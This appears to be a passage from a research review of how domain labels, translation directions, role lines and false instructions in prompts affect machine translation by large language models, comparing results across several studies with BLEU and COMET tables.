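They found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, when they prompted it with statements that one of three personas might make. With no statements in the prompt, each persona had a weight of one third. After 128 statements by one persona, its weight reached 0.95. In this experiment they observed the states but did not alter them.

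Besides averaging over known tasks, the small networks could handle new ones after training on enough different tasks. They did this by using statistics of the sequence itself, such as how often each number had come up. This information lay almost at right angles to the task vectors. Xie and colleagues' networks had failed on unseen concepts, but they had learned only five. The averaging formula may therefore describe the effect of a familiar label such as "legal" better than the effect of describing a kind of text that the model was not trained on.

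### Whether instructions and examples leave the same trace

A label states in words what examples show. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) studied whether labels and examples produce the same internal representation. They used function vectors, a method that Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. The method uses attention heads, the components that carry information from one word's position to another.

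The researchers record each attention head's average output on prompts where the model performs a task correctly. They then give the model prompts whose examples have mismatched answers, insert the recorded outputs one head at a time, and note which heads do most to restore the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the top heads' average outputs. Adding it to the hidden state for a question can make the model perform the task without instructions or examples.

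Davidson and colleagues extended the method to written instructions. In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare questions from below 20% to above 50%. The 20 most important attention heads for instructions and the 20 most important for examples had only seven in common in a model with 3 billion parameters, and four in one with 8 billion. Adding both the instruction vector and the example vector usually worked better than adding one, although adding the same vector twice sometimes worked as well as adding both.

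Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found much more overlap. They looked for heads whose output, when converted into words, describes the task. For example, on questions about capitals, one head's output corresponded to "cities" whether the prompt used an instruction or examples. On average, 73% of these heads appeared with both kinds of prompt.

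The two results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the answer, while Yang and colleagues chose them by the words in their output. Yang and colleagues' criterion is also lenient, requiring only one task-related word among the top ten in at least a tenth of the prompts. Restoring these heads' activity recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so they are only part of the mechanism. An instruction and a set of examples probably supply some of the same information through partly separate mechanisms, which would explain why a label can still help when examples are present.

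Yang and colleagues also observed competition between tasks. In a prompt that paired products with their makers, one pair, "Hwasong-6: North Korea", could also be read as product and country. The heads for "country" then became more active and those for "producer" less active, and the model was more likely to answer with a country. A false label might work the same way, though Yang and colleagues did not test one.

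*Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) locates the layers where models recognise that the task is translation. In models with 3 billion parameters, blocking attention to the prompt around those layers could stop translation altogether, while the last layers were much less necessary. These experiments concern task recognition, and a domain label may act at other layers.

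### What the account leaves open

The averaging account does not predict how strongly a particular model responds to a label. The response depends on the label's ratio, which none of these studies measured for a domain label in a translation prompt. If the ratio can be chosen freely, the account can fit almost any result after the fact, with a ratio near one when the label has no effect and a high ratio when the output follows the label.

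There is also evidence that language models are not strictly Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites research in which they violated the martingale property, which roughly means that a forecaster who updates correctly cannot expect its forecasts to drift in a particular direction. A model could violate this property and still shift towards the domain named in a label, but the exact percentages in the illustration would no longer follow.

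Xie and colleagues' theory covers only how models learn from ordinary text, but developers then train chat models to follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues found that instruction vectors worked much better in models that had received this later training, so a chat model may give a label more weight than the accuracy of such labels on the web would justify. It may also treat an obviously false label as the user's mistake, a possibility that a choice between law and IT doesn't include.

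Researchers could test the simple version of the account, however. If the label and the text are independent evidence, a given label should multiply the odds of its domain by the same factor for every sentence. To check this, researchers could take words that are translated differently in two domains and compare the probabilities of the two translations with and without the label. If the factor varied greatly between clear and ambiguous sentences, the model would be combining the label with the text in some other way.

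## Stating the task and the translation direction, correctly and wrongly

A translation prompt can describe the task by naming the target language ("into French"), naming the source language ("from German") or giving the model a role ("You are a machine translation system"). There is little reason to expect all three to have the same effect, though researchers often group them as task information.

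A prompt without worked examples has to name the target language, since a German sentence does not show whether the user wants it in French or Korean. Naming the wrong target language therefore requests a different translation, so it is not really a false label. If a user wants French but asks for Korean, a model that writes Korean has followed the prompt, even though its BLEU score against a French reference would be close to zero.

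The source language is a fact about the input, so a prompt can state it correctly or wrongly. Naming it should help mainly when the input is very short. "Gift", for example, means "poison" in German, so its French translation is "poison" if the source is German and "cadeau" if it is English. In a full sentence, the other words nearly always show which language it is.

A role line describes neither the input nor the output language. If the prompt already asks explicitly for a translation, the role line adds almost no information, though it might make the model more likely to reply with only the translation.

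### Naming the source language

The bare prompt in Gao and colleagues' study already names the target language. Their direction prompt begins the same request with a statement such as "This is a Spanish to French translation". This adds the source language but also repeats the target.

They compared the two prompts in all six directions between English, French and Spanish, using Flores-101, a set of Wikipedia sentences with translations in 101 languages. Each score is an average over three samples of 50 sentences. A lower TER is better.

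| Direction | BLEU, bare | BLEU, direction named | TER, bare | TER, direction named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French–English | 44.86 | 50.18 | 36.02 | 36.76 |
| Spanish–English | 25.42 | 27.10 | 70.35 | 67.81 |
| English–French | 45.03 | 45.85 | 42.11 | 40.89 |
| French–Spanish | 21.33 | 21.92 | 65.31 | 65.24 |
| English–Spanish | 23.00 | 23.47 | 62.28 | 62.69 |
| Spanish–French | 26.20 | 26.66 | 65.85 | 63.72 |

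BLEU rose in all six directions, but more than half of the total gain came from French–English. In three of the other directions, the gain was about half a point, which is small for samples of 50 sentences.

The French–English result is also odd. BLEU rose by 5.3 points, which would normally mean fewer edits, but TER got slightly worse, as it also did for English–Spanish. With the bare prompt, ChatGPT's output needed almost as few edits as Google Translate's (a TER of 36.02 against 35.48) but scored nearly five BLEU points lower. The bare prompt's BLEU score may therefore be unusually low, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

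Gao and colleagues also compared the prompts on two sets of news sentences, where naming the direction added 0.85 and 1.00 BLEU against a single reference. On four sets of different kinds of text, it added between 0.26 (conversation) and 2.13 (news). Scores rose in all twelve comparisons, so the longer prompt probably did help ChatGPT a little.

It is less clear that naming the source language was responsible. Gao and colleagues took their bare prompt from Jiao and colleagues (2023), who compared three prompts that ChatGPT suggested. One of them, "Translate these sentences from [source] to [target]", names both languages. The three performed about equally well, and the best was the one that Gao and colleagues adopted, which omits the source language. If naming the source language helped, the prompt that named it should have performed best.

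Gao and colleagues suggest that stating the task makes ChatGPT concentrate on the current input, but the gain could also come from repeating the target language. To separate these explanations, they would have needed a prompt with a false source language, such as "This is a Dutch to English translation" above a French sentence. They tested prompts that stated a false domain, but none that stated a false translation direction.

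### Giving the model a role

Peng and colleagues reasoned that ChatGPT's training as a conversational system might make its translations worse. They therefore put "You are a machine translation system." in the system message, a field for standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request. They did not change the request, which named only the target language.

They tested this on 1,012 sentences from Flores-200, a larger version of the same collection, at temperature zero. Asterisks mark statistically significant COMET gains.

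| Direction | COMET, no role | COMET, role | BLEU, no role | BLEU, role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 66.4 | 67.2* | 45.1 | 45.3 |
| English–Romanian | 92.4 | 92.9* | 40.6 | 40.8 |
| German–English | 77.2 | 77.5* | 43.5 | 44.1 |
| Chinese–Romanian | 73.8 | 74.1* | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| Romanian–Chinese | 58.9 | 59.1* | 37.7 | 38.0 |
| Chinese–English | 71.3 | 71.5 | 26.4 | 26.7 |
| Romanian–English | 80.6 | 80.8 | 41.8 | 41.9 |
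| English–German | 69.3 | 69.4 | 40.6 | 40.4 |

This is better evidence than Gao and colleagues had, because the test sets were about 20 times larger than their samples and the model's randomness had little effect on the results. But the effect is tiny. COMET rose by 0.3 points on average and BLEU hardly changed. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered ChatGPT's English–Chinese COMET score by 4.3 points, more than five times the largest gain from the role line.

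The role line may have been more useful for reducing the remarks that ChatGPT added to its translations. When translating between Chinese and Romanian, ChatGPT often followed the translation with a remark, for example that the translation might vary with the context. Peng and colleagues wrote patterns to find such remarks and deleted them before scoring. Fewer outputs needed this cleaning when the prompt included the role line. The table leaves out most of that benefit because the scores come from the cleaned text. However, the researchers admit that the cleaning was rough, so leftover remarks could account for part of the COMET gain in those two directions.

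Peng and colleagues did not try a wrong role. *Prompting ChatGPT for Translation* (He, 2024) expresses doubt that a single line can turn a chatbot into a translation system, and reports a comparison that comes closer to a control. GPT-4 translated an English magazine article about time travel into Chinese. One prompt began "You are a professional popular science translator." Another had "author" in place of "translator", and a third had no role. Four university lecturers graded the results without knowing which came from a machine.

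*The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews He's study and reports that the translator role did best. The study itself concludes more cautiously that borrowing such concepts from translation studies did little to improve quality. It used a single article and graded one translation per prompt, so a small difference between "translator" and "author" could easily be chance. In an earlier test, He ran each prompt three times on a sample sentence, and the ratings were similar for all the prompts.

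Research on other tasks also suggests that roles change the style of answers. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) covers 1,140 questions and 38 expert roles, with a language model judging the answers. Overall, roles made little difference to the scores. Answers with a role seemed more expert and better structured, but were harder to read and less direct. Roles worked best for advice in fields such as medicine and psychology. The questions were artificial, and the judge may have favoured professional-sounding vocabulary.

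Irrelevant details in a role can do more damage. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found in *Principled Personas* that such details could lower accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. A plain role line for a translator contains none, which may be one reason it is mostly harmless.

### False instructions above correct examples

Researchers have tested false task statements most thoroughly in prompts that also contain correct worked examples. Chitale, Gala and Dabre (2024), in *An Empirical Study of In-context Learning in LLMs for Machine Translation*, kept the examples fixed and changed only the instruction above them. For translation from English into German, their five conditions looked like this:

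| Condition | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Standard | Translate this from English into German: |
| None | (examples only) |
| Generic | Perform the task based on the examples provided: |
| Opposite direction | Translate this from German into English: |
| Unrelated task | A request to write a headline or judge a review, for example |

The experiments used six models with about 7 billion parameters each. Two were base models, Llama 2 and BLOOM, trained only to continue text. The other four were further-trained versions of these: Llama 2 Chat, BLOOMZ (for many tasks), and ALMA and a retrained BLOOM (both for translation). The Llama family translated between English and Czech, German or Russian, and the BLOOM family between English and Bengali, Hindi or Tamil. Each prompt had one, four or eight examples.

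The false instructions had little effect. All six models still translated into the language of the examples, with slightly lower quality. The base models hardly reacted. Llama 2 Chat and BLOOMZ were more sensitive, especially with a single example, but became less so as examples were added. The two translation models were largely unaffected, even with one example, although Chitale and colleagues had expected them to depend heavily on the instruction because their training had always used a particular wording.

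The language names in the prompts may have weakened the effect. In the standard layout, each sentence follows the name of its language, so the prompt ends with "German:" just before the model starts to write. The examples were fixed, so these names probably stayed in place when the instruction changed. If they did, even the prompt with the opposite instruction showed the true direction several times.

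Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, varied the wording inside the examples. They gave XGLM, a multilingual model with 7.5 billion parameters, eight translated sentence pairs, with the same words between the two sentences of each pair. The BLEU scores below are averages over six translation directions between English, German and Russian.

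| Reasonable wording | BLEU | Unreasonable wording | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate from [source] to [target]: | 24.70 | Translate from [target] to [source]: | 24.83 |
| Translate to [target]: | 24.50 | Compile to [target]: | 24.50 |
| can be translated to | 24.98 | can be summarized as | 25.10 |
| is equivalent to | 12.07 | is not equivalent to | 11.57 |
| Correct language name before each half | 9.85 | Source language's name before both | 10.26 |

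The right and wrong versions never differed by more than half a point, and the unreasonable wording scored slightly higher in three of the five rows. The choice of wording mattered far more than whether it was correct. A bare equals sign between the halves gave the best score, 25.12, about 15 points more than the correct language names.

However, the prompt repeated the false instruction "Translate from English to German" eight times, each time between a German sentence and its English translation. The phrase therefore works as a marker for German-to-English translation, much like a domain tag with an arbitrary name. The prompt has in effect redefined the phrase, so the model does not have to ignore it. Chitale and colleagues gave the false instruction only once, at the top, which is the fairer test of a contradiction.

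When Zhu, Liu and colleagues reversed all eight example pairs instead, XGLM's score for translating German into English fell from 37.37 BLEU to 3.42. With half of the pairs reversed, it still scored above 35. The last examples mattered most. With seven pairs reversed, the model scored 14.60 if the correct pair came last and 5.36 if it came first.

These prompts seem to have had only an equals sign between the two sentences and no instruction. They show how strongly the model followed the examples, but there was no written direction for the examples to override.

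Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, found a similar drop in Llama 2 7B with prompts that did include a written translation instruction. Translating from German into English, the model scored 73.5 COMET with one German–English example, but only 56.0 with one English–German example and 44.4 with three. The output sometimes contained Chinese characters, emojis or times of day, so the model had not simply switched to the opposite direction.

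### Why examples outweigh the instruction

The averaging account of how labels work offers a simple explanation, which is that an instruction is a single piece of evidence and each example adds another. Suppose that an instruction is nine times more likely to appear with the direction it states than with the opposite one, as in the earlier illustration, and that an example is 20 times more likely. Both numbers are invented. If the instruction is wrong and there are no examples, the true direction has a probability of 10%. One correct example raises it to 69%, two raise it to 98%, and four raise it above 99.9%.

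This would explain why the chat models reacted most when they had only one example. Their training to follow instructions probably also raises the ratio for the instruction.

Examples also contain more information than an instruction. "Translate this from English into German" does not show how long the output should be, whether to add a comment or where to stop. Eight sentence pairs show all of this, along with the direction. Chitale and colleagues found that scrambling characters or words in the examples generally lowered translation quality, even when the instruction was correct. Errors in the example translations usually did more harm than errors in the source sentences.

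That fits the idea that a model takes the output language mainly from the translated half of each pair. In a further experiment, Chitale and colleagues gave models examples with the right target language but a different source language, and most models did about as well as with matching examples. Zhu, Chen and colleagues got mixed results. For English into German, three French–German examples were nearly as good as matching ones (66.0 COMET against 69.8), but for German into English, three Chinese–English examples were much worse (54.8 against 75.0). Models evidently take more from their examples than the target language.

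The instruction's position probably matters too. Chitale and colleagues put their instruction at the top of the prompt, with up to eight examples between it and the new sentence. Both they and Zhu, Liu and colleagues found that the examples closest to the new sentence had the most influence. A false instruction placed only at the end might therefore have more effect, but neither group tested one. Zhu, Liu and colleagues did put false wording at the end of the prompt, but they also put it in every example.

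These results don't show what happens without examples, which is how most people ask a chatbot for a translation. An instruction can be weak evidence when the prompt also contains eight sentence pairs, but without those pairs it can be the only thing that identifies the target language.

### Output in the wrong language

When a prompt has no examples, the typical failure is off-target output, which is text in a language other than the one requested. *OLA* (2026) treats this as part of a wider problem called language confusion. A model told to respond in Hindi may write the whole answer in another language, or switch to one for a sentence or a single word. *OLA* concludes from earlier research that control over the output language of multilingual models is still imperfect.

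In *Building Accurate Translation-Tailored LLMs with Language Aware Instruction Tuning*, Zan, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 51,000 sentence pairs between English and either Chinese or German, each with an instruction that named the translation direction. They then asked it to translate in directions it had not been trained on, without giving examples. Between French and German, over 90% of the output was in the wrong language, although the instruction named the right one.

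The training data may explain this. Every German sentence in them came with an English translation, so the model could determine the output language from the source sentence alone and did not need the words "to English". When the instruction changed to "to French", it presumably kept translating into English. This also explains why requests for English, such as Czech to English, almost never went wrong.

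Zhu, Chen and colleagues saw the same kind of failure after training Llama 2 only on translation into English. When they asked it to translate from English, the model often just repeated the source sentence. It seems to have learned that its output should be in English, which the source sentence already was.

Zan and colleagues' solution was to train the model on deliberately false directions. They took a correct pair, say a German sentence and its English translation, and replaced the instruction with one for a different direction, such as English to Chinese. For these examples they used the loss

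−log(1 − P(translation | false instruction, source sentence))

where P is the probability that the model gives to the translation. Training adjusts the model to make the loss smaller. If P is 0.9, the loss is 2.3, and if P is 0.01, it is only 0.01. The model therefore learns that the English translation is a bad answer when the instruction names Chinese. To lower the loss without unlearning its correct translations, it has to use the direction in the instruction.

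This second stage lasted only 100 training steps and included ordinary translation examples with correct instructions. The table shows the percentage of output in the wrong language.

| Requested direction | Ordinary training only | After training on false directions |
|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| English to Czech | 22.4 | 5.1 |
| English to Ukrainian | 83.5 | 15.4 |
| English to Japanese | 96.9 | 88.6 |
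| French and German, either way | 93.8 and 99.5 | 1.2 and 2.2 |
| Average of ten directions | 41.9 | 12.0 |

In a second experiment, on translation between Chinese, German and Korean, the average fell from 92.5% to 0.3%. Translation quality barely changed in the directions the model had trained on. Japanese remained a problem, which the researchers attributed to LLaMA's poor vocabulary for non-Western languages.

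Chirkova and colleagues withheld correct domain tags during training so that their system would depend on them less. Zan and colleagues supplied wrong translation directions so that their model would depend on the instruction more. These opposite aims make sense because a model can often infer the domain from the sentence itself, but never the language the user wants.

They also tried changing the prompt. Writing it in the target language lowered the average across the ten directions in the table from 41.9% to 33.8%. Adding five correct examples lowered it only to 37.7% and did not help between French and German. A separate version, trained with the instruction after the sentence, averaged 34.7%.

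The failure of the examples limits how far the earlier results apply. Examples outweighed instructions in Chitale and colleagues' models, but this model had been trained to translate in only a few fixed directions, and neither an instruction nor examples could easily redirect it. Whether a label has any influence depends on whether the model had to use it during training.

### Misspelt instructions and newer models

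Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, examined how much of the instruction more recent models need. They added random typos, realistic misspellings ("Tranzlate dhiss"), clumsy phrasing and casual shorthand to four prompts from entries to a 2024 translation competition, but left the names of the two languages and the sentence to translate intact. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, translated 500 passages in each of three directions, with no example translations in the prompt.

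Clumsy or casual phrasing did little harm, and one of the four prompts tended to score higher with the altered phrasing. Spelling errors did more damage. But the choice among the four correct prompts mattered more than most of the realistic errors, and the best prompt for one model could be the worst for another. For example, a plain "Translate the following text from [source] to [target]" suited Qwen2.5 best but led Gemini to write in the wrong language more often.

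Where scores fell, the translation itself was often still good, but most models had started to add other text, such as an introductory phrase, a copy of the source sentence or a paraphrase of the prompt. These additions resemble the stray remarks in Peng and colleagues' experiment, and they can account for part of a prompt's measured effect on "translation quality". The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose lower scores more often reflected worse translations.

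Heavy errors also made off-target output more common in every model and direction. COMET may give a high score to a Russian translation when the prompt specified Ukrainian, so a study of direction labels that relies on COMET alone could miss the failure it is meant to detect.

The researchers then made the instructions practically unreadable, with openings like "Reaajaky fgo trormm". Two language names and a sentence were often still enough for models to produce a valid translation. Some models first tried to repair the text, and in one case Llama 3.1 treated it as a cipher and "decoded" it into a phrase about a life line.

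*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains that web text contains many bilingual passages in which each sentence follows the name of its language, so models learn to associate that pattern with translation before any special training. Schmidtová and colleagues tested a prompt like this, with the language names as the only instruction. It did reasonably well, but not as well as the best full instructions. XGLM, an older model, had scored worst with almost the same layout.

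Newer models still differ in how well they keep to the task. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, tested 15 systems, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, on 22 language pairs. With their first prompt, some models wrote explanations instead of a translation in the target language. They therefore wrote two stricter prompts and used the one with the cleanest output for their main results. They did this to get output they could score reliably, and did not present the new wording as a way to improve the translations.

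The obvious next experiment is to give a current chat model a false translation direction and no examples. Schmidtová and colleagues garbled everything except the language names, and Zan and colleagues used false directions only in training. A good test would falsify only the source language, as in "Translate from Dutch to English" above a German sentence, because a false target language changes what counts as a correct answer. A capable model would probably translate the German and perhaps point out the mistake. The test would be harder with single words or closely related languages, such as Danish and Norwegian, because the input may not be enough to reveal the error.

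## Naming the correct domain

A correct domain label should help only modestly, because a model can often infer the domain from the text. Two groups tested this on ChatGPT in 2023 and both found a gain, but one group's BLEU gain was about ten times the other's.

### Two tests of ChatGPT

Gao and colleagues compared their bare, direction and domain prompts on four kinds of text. The scores are BLEU.

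| Text | Bare | Direction named | Domain named | Gain from domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 35.60 | 37.73 | 39.93 | +4.33 |
| E-commerce | 25.47 | 26.87 | 30.28 | +4.81 |
| Social media | 34.59 | 35.10 | 35.80 | +1.21 |
| Conversation | 34.93 | 35.19 | 36.25 | +1.32 |
| Average | 32.65 | 33.72 | 35.57 | +2.92 |

The direction prompt is a partial control because it also lengthens the request but does not mention the domain. It raised the average by 1.07, so the domain label raised it by 1.85 more than a different true label did.

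News and e-commerce gained most and have the most distinctive vocabulary. About a fifth of the words in each appeared in none of the other three sets, compared with 11% for social media and 7% for conversation. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that labels help most with specialised text. They may be right, but four domains are too few to be sure, and distinctive words also make a domain easier to recognise without a label, which should reduce the gain.

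A domain label can't do much for text that has no particular domain, such as Wikipedia sentences, which cover many topics. On these sentences, the label beat the bare prompt in five of six translation directions but beat the direction prompt in only two.

Peng and colleagues named the domain in the role line. For example, the system message described a machine translation system "that translates sentences in the biomedical domain". Their baseline had the same role line without the quoted words. Asterisks mark statistically significant COMET gains.

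| Test set | Sentences | COMET, no label | COMET, label | BLEU, no label | BLEU, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical, English–Chinese | 224 | 58.6 | 58.9 | 35.5 | 35.8 |
| Biomedical, Chinese–English | 241 | 58.7 | 59.6* | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| News, English–Chinese | 2,001 | 58.8 | 59.6* | 39.6 | 39.8 |
| News, English–German | 3,004 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 31.3 | 31.5 |
| E-commerce, English–Chinese | 530 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 43.5 | 43.8 |

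Naming the correct domain in the prompt raised ChatGPT's COMET score by half a point on average and its BLEU score by about a quarter of a point. On the two test sets where the gains were significant, ChatGPT overtook Google Translate in COMET but stayed about four points behind in BLEU.

On e-commerce text, Gao and colleagues reported a gain of 4.81 BLEU points, while Peng and colleagues reported a gain of 0.3. The metric does not explain the difference, since both groups used BLEU. The different baselines don't explain it either, because the role line alone had hardly changed BLEU in Peng and colleagues' earlier experiment.

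Sample size is a more likely explanation. Gao and colleagues used small samples and the web interface, where they could not set the temperature to zero, and both make large differences by chance more common. The languages and sentences may also have mattered, but Peng and colleagues' figures are the safer estimate of how a domain label affected ChatGPT's output in 2023.

### Whether the label changes the choice of words

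A label could correct a few important words in each text and still raise the BLEU score by only a quarter of a point. Man and colleagues built DMDTEval to look for such corrections. They used an alignment program to match English words with their Chinese counterparts in training sentences from five domains (education, law, news, science and spoken language), then built a small bilingual dictionary for each domain from the matches. If a word had different translations in different domains, they added it to a list of ambiguous words.

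They then marked these words by hand in 3,704 test sentences and corrected the program's mistakes, because bilingual annotators judged only 82% to 95% of the automatic matches fully correct, depending on the domain.

Disambiguation accuracy was calculated from words marked as ambiguous, which can include words that two domains simply translate with different synonyms. Every prompt averaged below 47%, but the same translations had respectable COMET scores, so many of the "errors" were probably acceptable alternatives. The measure is more useful for comparing prompts than for judging how often a model is wrong.

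Man and colleagues wrote ten prompts by adding domain information to four basic ones. They ran them on Qwen-2.5-7B, the best of five open models in a preliminary comparison. These are averages over the five domains:

| Basic prompt | Domain information | BLEU | COMET | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | None | 32.39 | 84.67 | 41.5 |
| | One label for the sentence | 32.98 | 85.18 | 44.6 |
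| | Labels for individual words | 31.85 | 84.19 | 39.1 |
| Step by step | None | 33.40 | 85.56 | 45.6 |
| | Label in the translation step | 33.99 | 86.06 | 46.5 |
| | Model identifies the domain first | 33.01 | 85.39 | 36.7 |
| Five examples | None | 32.27 | 85.10 | 42.1 |
| | Label on each example | 31.97 | 85.08 | 38.5 |
| Translate, then revise | None | 28.72 | 83.32 | 43.4 |
| | Label added | 32.89 | 85.33 | 44.2 |

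For the prompt that has the model identify the domain, the table shows averages calculated from the paper's scores for the five domains. These differ from the averages printed in the paper, which are 32.61 and 85.79.

A single label for the sentence raised BLEU by 0.59 and accuracy by about three percentage points. Using a model of the same family with twice as many parameters, without a label, raised BLEU almost six times as much, to 35.76.

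The gains in accuracy and BLEU came from different texts. On science, accuracy rose by 7.1 points and BLEU by 0.02. On spoken language, accuracy rose by 0.8 points and BLEU by 1.69, which was more than half of the total BLEU gain across the five domains. Better word senses therefore do not explain most of the rise in BLEU. The label may have made the spoken-language translations more conversational, but at a temperature of 0.8 some of the variation was chance.

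In an example from Man and colleagues, Qwen translated "system" in a legal sentence as 系统. When they named the domain as law, it used the correct 体系, as intended.

Their examples with "power" show how other ways of supplying the domain can fail. In the news sentence "It's clear he doesn't have any power", the reference translation of "power" is 权力 (authority). With labels on individual words, the model wrote 力量 (strength). When it had to identify the domain first, it wrote 权利 (rights), which is pronounced the same as 权力.

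Labels on individual words also seem to encourage word-by-word translation. In "He washed his hands in a basin", for example, the model translated the article "a" separately, though a Chinese writer would normally leave it out.

Adding a label to the revision prompt raised BLEU by 4.17, the largest gain in the table, and Man and colleagues single this out because the label helped in every domain. But the label mostly undid the damage from revising. Without a label, the revision prompt produced much worse translations than the plain request, and when both prompts had a label, the revised translations still scored slightly lower.

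### Other languages and another model

In translation from Chinese to English, a sentence label raised BLEU by 4.42 on education texts and lowered it by 2.03 on law. The scores for the five domains give an average gain of 0.99, although the paper prints 1.39.

From German to English, the label raised average BLEU from 22.1 to 26.8, and the score on medical text rose by ten points. But the step-by-step prompt scored 29.0 without a label, and adding one lowered its score to 27.3.

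On IT text, the bare German prompt had a COMET score of only 60.1. Adding the domain label raised COMET by 12 points but BLEU by less than one, so the bare prompt was probably failing outright on some sentences. A request to translate step by step raised COMET even more, so most of the improvement probably did not depend on naming the domain. Still, when Man and colleagues added a label, accuracy rose by 4.4 points for the plain request and 1.5 points for the step-by-step one.

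GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, gained only 0.37 BLEU and 0.14 COMET from a sentence label when translating into Chinese. Labels on the examples, which hurt Qwen, improved GPT-4o-mini's output by 0.93 BLEU and 0.89 COMET.

### An explicit label for a reasoning model

DeepSeek-R1 writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, so it has a chance to notice the domain by itself. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Do Large Reasoning Models Translate?*, had found that such models tended to score worse than ordinary ones on law, medicine and IT in metrics that use a reference translation. They suspected that the models were not paying enough attention to the domain and tried three prompts:

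- Plain: a request to translate the sentence.
- Explicit label: a statement that the sentence comes from, say, a law-related text, with an instruction to translate it in that domain's style.
- Maintain style: a request to translate the text "while maintaining the domain style of the source text".

The last prompt names no domain, so the model has to work out for itself which style to keep.

| Text | Prompt | BLEU | COMET | CometKiwi |
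|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT | Plain | 36.66 | 83.49 | 78.68 |
| | Explicit label | 34.20 | 82.94 | 79.33 |
| | Maintain style | 36.55 | 83.57 | 79.82 |
| Law | Plain | 39.16 | 84.97 | 82.35 |
| | Explicit label | 41.46 | 85.01 | 83.46 |
| | Maintain style | 40.57 | 85.32 | 83.54 |
| Medicine | Plain | 40.23 | 83.82 | 81.81 |
| | Explicit label | 38.92 | 83.38 | 82.57 |
| | Maintain style | 41.14 | 84.06 | 82.97 |

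The explicit label raised BLEU by 2.30 on law but lowered it by 2.46 on IT and 1.31 on medicine. COMET also fell on IT and medicine. Ye and colleagues write that both domain prompts significantly outperformed the plain prompt on "semantic metrics", meaning COMET and CometKiwi. For the explicit label, their table supports this only for CometKiwi.

It is hard to say which metric to believe. BLEU and COMET both use the reference, so they may have fallen because the label led the model to choose different but equally good wording. CometKiwi uses no reference, so its scores don't drop for that reason. But they also don't reflect whether a technical term matches the one a professional translator chose, and they may be higher just because the prompt asked for a more polished style. Kocmi and colleagues' comparison of whole systems suggests that with COMET losses this large, 0.55 on IT and 0.44 on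 medicine, human judges would usually prefer the plain prompt's translations. Only a human comparison of these particular translations could settle which prompt's are better.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the label worked for legal texts because they have a rigid structure and formulaic phrasing. This fits the scores, since BLEU rose on law while COMET barely moved. The model probably came closer to the standard phrases in the reference translations without expressing the meaning much better. "IT style" is a vaguer instruction, because menu items, error messages and manuals are all written differently.

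### Letting the model infer the domain

The "maintain style" prompt had the best COMET and CometKiwi scores in all three domains. Ye and colleagues conclude that letting a model infer the domain is better than naming it. Man and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite. When Qwen had to identify the domain before translating, its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 36.7%, and from 57.7% to 46.5% for German to English.

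DeepSeek-R1 is far stronger than Qwen-2.5-7B and presumably recognises domains more reliably. But ability can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o-mini also did worse when it had to identify the domain first, scoring 2.06 BLEU and 3.50 COMET lower than with the ordinary step-by-step prompt.

The results conflict partly because the two studies use different baselines and measures. Man and colleagues compare the domain-identification prompt with a step-by-step prompt, which already did better than a plain request. When Qwen identified the domain, it scored 0.62 higher on BLEU and 0.72 higher on COMET than with the plain request. Ye and colleagues used a plain request as their baseline and did not measure disambiguation accuracy, the only measure on which Qwen did clearly worse than with the plain request. On the metrics that both studies use, Qwen's results do not contradict those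 of Ye and colleagues, but GPT-4o-mini's results do.

Another difference between the prompts is that Man and colleagues' requires the model to name a domain, whereas "maintaining the domain style" does not. The model's answer then becomes part of the text it is continuing. That answer comes entirely from the source sentence, so it adds no evidence, but a model that has learned to rely on labels may treat it as if it did. In the averaging account of labels, this would be a mistake because the model would count the same clues twice. If the answer is wrong, the model has also given itself a false label.

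One of Man and colleagues' examples is the headline "Is there a suicide contagion on Wall Street?" The step-by-step prompt produced a phrase meaning a high incidence of suicide, which agrees with the reference. When the model identified the domain first, it used 传播, a word for spreading or transmission. Man and colleagues suggest that the model may have taken the headline for economics instead of news. "News" describes the genre and "economics" the topic, so "economics" would have been a reasonable answer, although the expected answer was "news".

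### Training a model to use domain hints

A model can also learn to infer domains through further training. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model for Multi-Domain Translation*, trained LLaMA-2-7b on 10,000 translated sentences from each of four domains. In one version, they also trained the model to write a hint describing the source sentence's domain and style, and to translate with that hint in its prompt. They wrote the training hints by hand.

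The researchers tested the models on 25 sets of German–English text and 22 sets of Chinese–English text, in both directions. At test time, either the model generated the hint or the researchers supplied one, which was either correct or picked at random from their list.

| Hint | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 28.10 | 82.13 |
| Random | 28.35 | 82.25 |
| Written by the model | 28.68 | 82.37 |
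| Correct | 29.13 | 82.64 |

With the correct hint, the model scored 1.03 BLEU points higher than an ordinarily trained model, but that difference also includes the effect of the training method. Comparing correct with random hints isolates the effect of the hint's content, and the correct hints scored higher by 0.78 BLEU and 0.39 COMET. Even with random hints, the model scored slightly higher than the ordinarily trained one, so some of the benefit came from the training method.

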